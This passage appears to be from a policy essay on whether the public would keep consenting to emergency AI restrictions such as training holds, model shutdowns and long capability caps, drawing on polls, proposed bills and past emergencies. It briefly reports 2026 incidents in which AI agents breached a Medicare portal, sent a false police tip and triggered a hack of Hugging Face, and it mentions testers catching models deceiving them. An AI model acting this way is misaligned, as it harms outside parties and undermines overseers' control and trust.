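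People therefore want the government to act even though they have little confidence in those who run it, as many did in England in January 2021. The AI Policy Institute found that 62% preferred government-led standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. People agree less on who exactly should be in charge. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. It is odd that so many chose the industry when so few people trust AI companies' leaders. Some may think only the industry understands the technology well enough to regulate it.

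### Support outside the United States

The most useful international evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries, highest in China, the UK and the US and lowest in India and South Africa.

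Lundgren and Tallberg also showed people pairs of imaginary plans for regulating AI. The plans varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan that put safety first than one that put innovation first. That effect was about four times as large as the effect of either of the other two features.

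The preference for safety was modest in India and not statistically significant in China. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred to have governments rather than companies make the rules, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms.

Neither trust in government nor left-right ideology predicted whether people supported regulation, which fits the American pattern of people wanting rules from politicians they distrust. People who saw AI as risky supported regulation more. However, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that political alignment was strongly linked to support for legal requirements in a 2023 German survey. The two studies used different questions, and an average across seven countries can miss a political divide in one of them.

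### What could the public see of the 2026 incidents?

In 2026, AI agents did several things that their makers had not intended, but hardly anyone outside the companies could have noticed at the time. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the breach had only minor direct effects but was unacceptable.

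In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic published an account of its models' unintended actions on real websites on 9 October. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. The public learned about most of these incidents months later, largely from the companies responsible.

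People could also hear warnings from inside the industry. Common Dreams reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10%, but said that "the risk from present models is low". Data for Progress published its poll on the Sanders-Casar bill the day after Coxon resigned, so most respondents had probably answered before they could hear about his resignation.

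The delays limit what polls can show about the public's reaction. Annenberg interviewed people in June and July, while some of the incidents were happening, but respondents could not react to events that nobody had disclosed. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polled in late September, after the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach but before Anthropic's October account.

The polls show little sign that opinion had moved by then. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, compared with AP-NORC's 64% in September. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which it described as little changed since March. These polls did not measure whether people had heard of any particular incident. If few had, their unchanged views are weak evidence of how they would respond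 to one.

News of AI failures may still influence opinion over a longer period. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) surveyed people in Switzerland in 2022 and 2023, before and after programs such as ChatGPT became widely known. Acceptance of AI fell and demand for human control rose, particularly for medical decisions. The study suggests reports of errors and bias contributed, but it did not test this. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear power, where prominent events have strongly affected what rules people want. An experiment could test the effect of AI accidents by giving a random half of participants a report of the Medicare breach before asking everyone about restrictions.

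Opinion about data centres did change quickly. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61% overall, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Large majorities of voters also opposed them in the November exit polls, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Politicians campaigned on the issue, so the buildings alone may not explain the change. But people can see a data centre being built nearby and worry about their electricity bills, whereas they knew of the rogue agents only from reports.

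## Would emergency restrictions on AI keep public consent?

An order to stop training new AI systems would bind a handful of companies. Everyone else could carry on as before, so the order would need public support but little public compliance. An order to switch off a chatbot that millions of people use would require far more from the public, who would have to do without it or at least not try to get around the order.

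A limit on AI training resembles electronic surveillance because both need the cooperation of only a few companies. Losing access to a chatbot is more like petrol rationing because people notice it on the first day.

The companies' willingness to comply also matters. A company that stops training while a rival secretly continues will fall behind, so Levi's theory of contingent consent should apply to AI companies much as it does to taxpayers. Inspectors could reassure each company that the others had stopped. Employees who agreed with the rule might also report breaches.

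No government appears to have ordered a long halt to AI training, so any forecast of how the public would react must be inferred from other emergencies and from polls.

### What the proposals would do

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require companies to assess the risks of their most advanced models, let outsiders test them, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

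The law would also impose a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve its successors, according to a passage quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The waiting period is meant to prevent AI systems from building ever better versions of themselves without human involvement.

A company could go on training other models during this wait, and Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he wants the government to be able to block the release or training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a procedure that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgments while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature.

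The AI Kill Switch Act would create an emergency power over particular systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

*AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Days earlier, OpenAI had announced that one of its agents went rogue in a security test and triggered a hack of the AI start-up Hugging Face.

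In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, 86% of likely voters favoured an off switch for AI, but the institute did not ask them what it should switch off. The institute describes three levels of control: restricting specialised chips, cutting off access to one model, and cutting a data centre's power and network connections. The last would presumably also stop unrelated services in the same building. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who decides on a shutdown, what it should cover and when it is justified.

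The Sanders-Casar bill goes furthest because its pause on advanced AI has no fixed length. Once a new federal agency had set rules, companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

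Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but a strict regulator might conclude that it bans products people already use. The bill's official summary defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill also bans systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive humans, and testers have already caught current models deceiving them. Many voters who support the bill may not expect it to cover existing products.

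### Where leaders stand

President Trump opposes strong outside control of AI. In September he told the United Nations that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" it and described AI as a race that the United States was winning against China. A week later he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

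The heads of several AI companies want more than that. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably when Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, but the detailed plan in November was received coolly outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control.

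The charge is plausible in principle. A large company can afford auditors and risk assessments that a new competitor cannot, and a wait that applied to everyone could help the leading companies stay ahead. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying AI rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted rules mainly to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite. Anthropic could still gain from the plan, but the plan is not an obvious attempt to escape responsibility.

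Some people who want strict rules distrust Amodei as well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and objects to letting the industry police itself. Distrust of AI companies can therefore reduce support for a restriction they propose, even among people who would like a stricter one. It may reduce support less when the companies oppose the restriction.

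In September, the Sanders-Casar bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Democrats will control both houses from January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), but Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

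The president's position could affect public consent as much as it affects the vote in Congress. If voters take cues from political leaders, a pause that Democrats passed over Trump's objections could soon lose much of its Republican support. An emergency order from Trump might keep more support in both parties because it would go against his usual message, much as Republican governors' stay-at-home appeals persuaded Democratic counties in 2020. This argument rests on an analogy, and Democrats might instead suspect Trump of punishing a company he disliked.

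### Three possible restrictions

The table compares a 90-day hold on training, a month without a widely used model, and a years-long cap on AI capabilities. All its entries are inferences.

| | 90-day hold on training | Month without a widely used model | Cap lasting years |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people lose | Almost nothing at first, then a delay in getting better models | A tool they rely on and, for some, income | Improvements they have never had, possibly including medical treatments |
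| What danger they can see | A report of an incident or a failed test | Perhaps some damage, such as a hack | Mostly forecasts |
| How long consent must last | Three months, plus any extension | One month, with the full cost from the first day | Several elections |
| What success looks like | Companies fix a known fault and resume | The service returns in a safer form | No catastrophe, which is also what people would see if there had been no danger |

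### A 90-day hold on training

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports a milder, voluntary version, in which Anthropic postponed the main training of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company said it wanted more time to protect the models from theft and make their behaviour more reliable, and that no incident had caused the delay. Customers kept the models they already had, so few would have noticed without the announcement. Because Anthropic chose this delay, it does not show how the public or an unwilling company would react to an order.

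Public alarm would probably not last the full 90 days, since terrorism warnings and foiled attacks raised concern for only days or weeks. But people might accept a hold on training without lasting alarm, as they did airport security, because it would burden most of them even less.

The end of the 90 days would be harder for the government. Officials could explain what the hold had achieved if the companies had found and repaired a specific fault, but if the companies had found nothing, officials would have to extend the hold or let it lapse with little to show for it. The Israeli experiments on security powers suggest that the public would accept an extension more readily than the original order. Investors and AI companies would have more reason to fight it, because they would be losing money.

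A short hold may also achieve little. Lifland, who works on AI forecasting at the AI Futures Project, estimated how long different measures would delay an AI system that could fully automate AI research and one that could do nearly all white-collar work.

If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks if it stayed in force. Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime.

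These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. If the figures are roughly right, a 90-day hold on training would gain little time unless research stopped too. The restriction easiest to explain to the public would then be less useful than a waiting period, which most people couldn't notice or check.

### A month without a widely used model

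If a company switched off its model everywhere on government orders, users could not evade the order and could only move to another company's model. That would be a nuisance for most people, but if the rival models shared the same fault, the government might have to withdraw them too. It could do much less about a model that people had downloaded, since their copies would keep working.

Italy provides a small test case. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority was concerned about the use of personal data for training, a recent data leak and the lack of an age check. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called the decision disproportionate, so officials disagreed publicly about the order. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after telling users more about how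 it used their data, giving them a way to object and adding an age check.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the work that programmers in Italy and other European countries posted on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They first found that Italian programmers' output fell sharply for about two working days and then recovered. Internet searches and network data suggested that many Italians had quickly turned to tools that hide a user's location. In a later study with more programmers, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

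Italians who evaded the block did not necessarily reject the decision. The order applied to OpenAI, not its users, and someone could approve of stronger privacy rules while still wanting help with code. The evasion does show that blocking a service in one country may not stop people there from using it. If the danger came from the system itself, as in a loss-of-control scenario, a national block would also leave the system running in other countries.

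ChatGPT had been available for only four months when Italy lost access to it. Many more people now depend on AI for their work, so a month without it would probably disrupt that work more, although they also have more alternatives. Programmers may also have been unusually good at getting around the block.

Later suspensions have been narrower or brief. In early 2025 Italy acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over privacy, and South Korea stopped new downloads of the DeepSeek app for about two months, though people who already had it could keep using it. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Musk's chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children. The victims were visible in that case, and most users had other chatbots. None of these governments withdrew a service that much of the country needed for work.

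The public would probably support an emergency shutdown at first if a model had just caused obvious damage. Support would be harder to keep in the third week, when the damage was no longer news and a translator or small software company was still losing income. Evidence from Covid-19 suggests that replacing lost income would help most. This might be expensive, because far more people use these models than ever had to isolate at one time.

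Officials would also have to decide whether anyone could keep using the model. A hospital might have a good case, but so might a bank or an army. Clear rules would probably help, as with priority milk and oranges in wartime Britain. People might accept a few published exemptions but resent a large company that negotiated privately to keep its access. Hidden exemptions could also encourage evasion, since users would conclude that others were not doing their share.

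### A cap lasting years

A long cap could leave today's products in place, so people would miss out only on future ones. That should be easier to accept than a ban on seeing friends, except for people waiting for an advance that AI might bring. Casar is excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", and Amodei says he entered the field hoping to speed up medical research. A patient whose treatment might have come sooner would be an identifiable victim of the cap, while the people it protected would never know that it had protected them.

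British food rationing lasted 14 years, but the main parties stopped agreeing on it after the war. A cap on AI would have no victory to mark its end. It would also suffer badly from the prevention paradox, in which a measure that prevents harm looks unnecessary because the harm never happens.

Enforcement would probably get harder too. As computing becomes cheaper and training methods improve, smaller companies could build what only the largest can build now. A cap that applied to a handful of companies in its first year might apply to hundreds by its tenth, and eventually to universities or hobbyists. The government could then need broad voluntary compliance, which a limit on training doesn't require at first.

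Foreign rivals are the most serious difficulty. If people heard about better models in China, they would see a drawback of the cap without seeing its benefit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Casar says some people in the technology industry have made the same objection to his bill.

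Roussel and colleagues use game theory to examine when a country would gain from a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both. In a simplified version where the loser gets nothing, a country whose rival has paused does better by racing only if

0.85 × p − 0.15 × C > q

where p is its chance of winning if it races, q is its chance if it also pauses, and C is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning.

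Suppose racing would raise a country's chance of winning from 50% to 90%. It should still pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.8 times as bad as winning would be good. If racing would raise the chance only to 60%, the country should pause even if it thinks a catastrophe would be much less bad than winning would be good. The temptation to cheat therefore depends heavily on how much a country could improve its chance of winning by racing while its rival pauses.

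A pause can fail even when it is in both countries' interests, because neither trusts the other to stop. In another of the model's outcomes, the leading country pauses and the one behind races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but may be growing, because experts and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI.

The model treats each country as one rational decision-maker, so it can't be used to predict whether voters would keep supporting a pause. But C depends on what people believe. If years without a catastrophe made the danger seem smaller, C would fall and racing would look more attractive. A successful cap could therefore weaken its own public support. Regular public tests of what capped systems could do might slow this decline by giving people newer evidence than an old warning.

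Lifland and Amodei disagree about whether such a cap is necessary. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an early pause followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small without a pause, and fears that a pause would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

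Other people want an agreement with China but not necessarily a ban. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, wants an enforceable deal between Trump and President Xi Jinping but prefers a "more measured approach" than the Sanders-Casar bill. Trump and Xi took a smaller step in September, when the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline.

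### Would consent last?

The best argument that emergency restrictions on AI would keep public consent is that a limit on training would require very little of most people. Majorities in both parties already worry about AI and say they would accept slower development, and the companies that would bear most of the cost are widely distrusted. Public consent also doesn't depend on trust in the government, as England's lockdown of January 2021 showed.

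A restriction whose costs fall on a few companies gives them a strong reason to fight it. They can pay lobbyists for years, while their opponents are mostly voters who rank AI near the bottom of their priorities. Public support could remain high in polls and still fail to protect the restriction if hardly anyone chose candidates based on the issue. Companies could also turn customers against the restriction by blaming the government for every delayed product or higher price.

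The lack of visible victims would make the threat easier to doubt. The Hugging Face hack harmed a company that many people had never heard of, and a fault found in a model before its release harms nobody. Officials would be asking the public to trust experts who either work for AI companies or depend on those companies for access to models. Independent evaluators could help, but only if the public trusted them.

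A 90-day hold would probably keep public consent even without a visible disaster, because so few people would have to change what they do. The public could accept a month without a widely used model after a serious incident, if people had alternatives or compensation. A cap lasting years probably could not rely on today's support. It would need backing from leaders in both parties and a way to verify that China was stopping too, because voters could otherwise see the cap as a sacrifice that only their own country was making.
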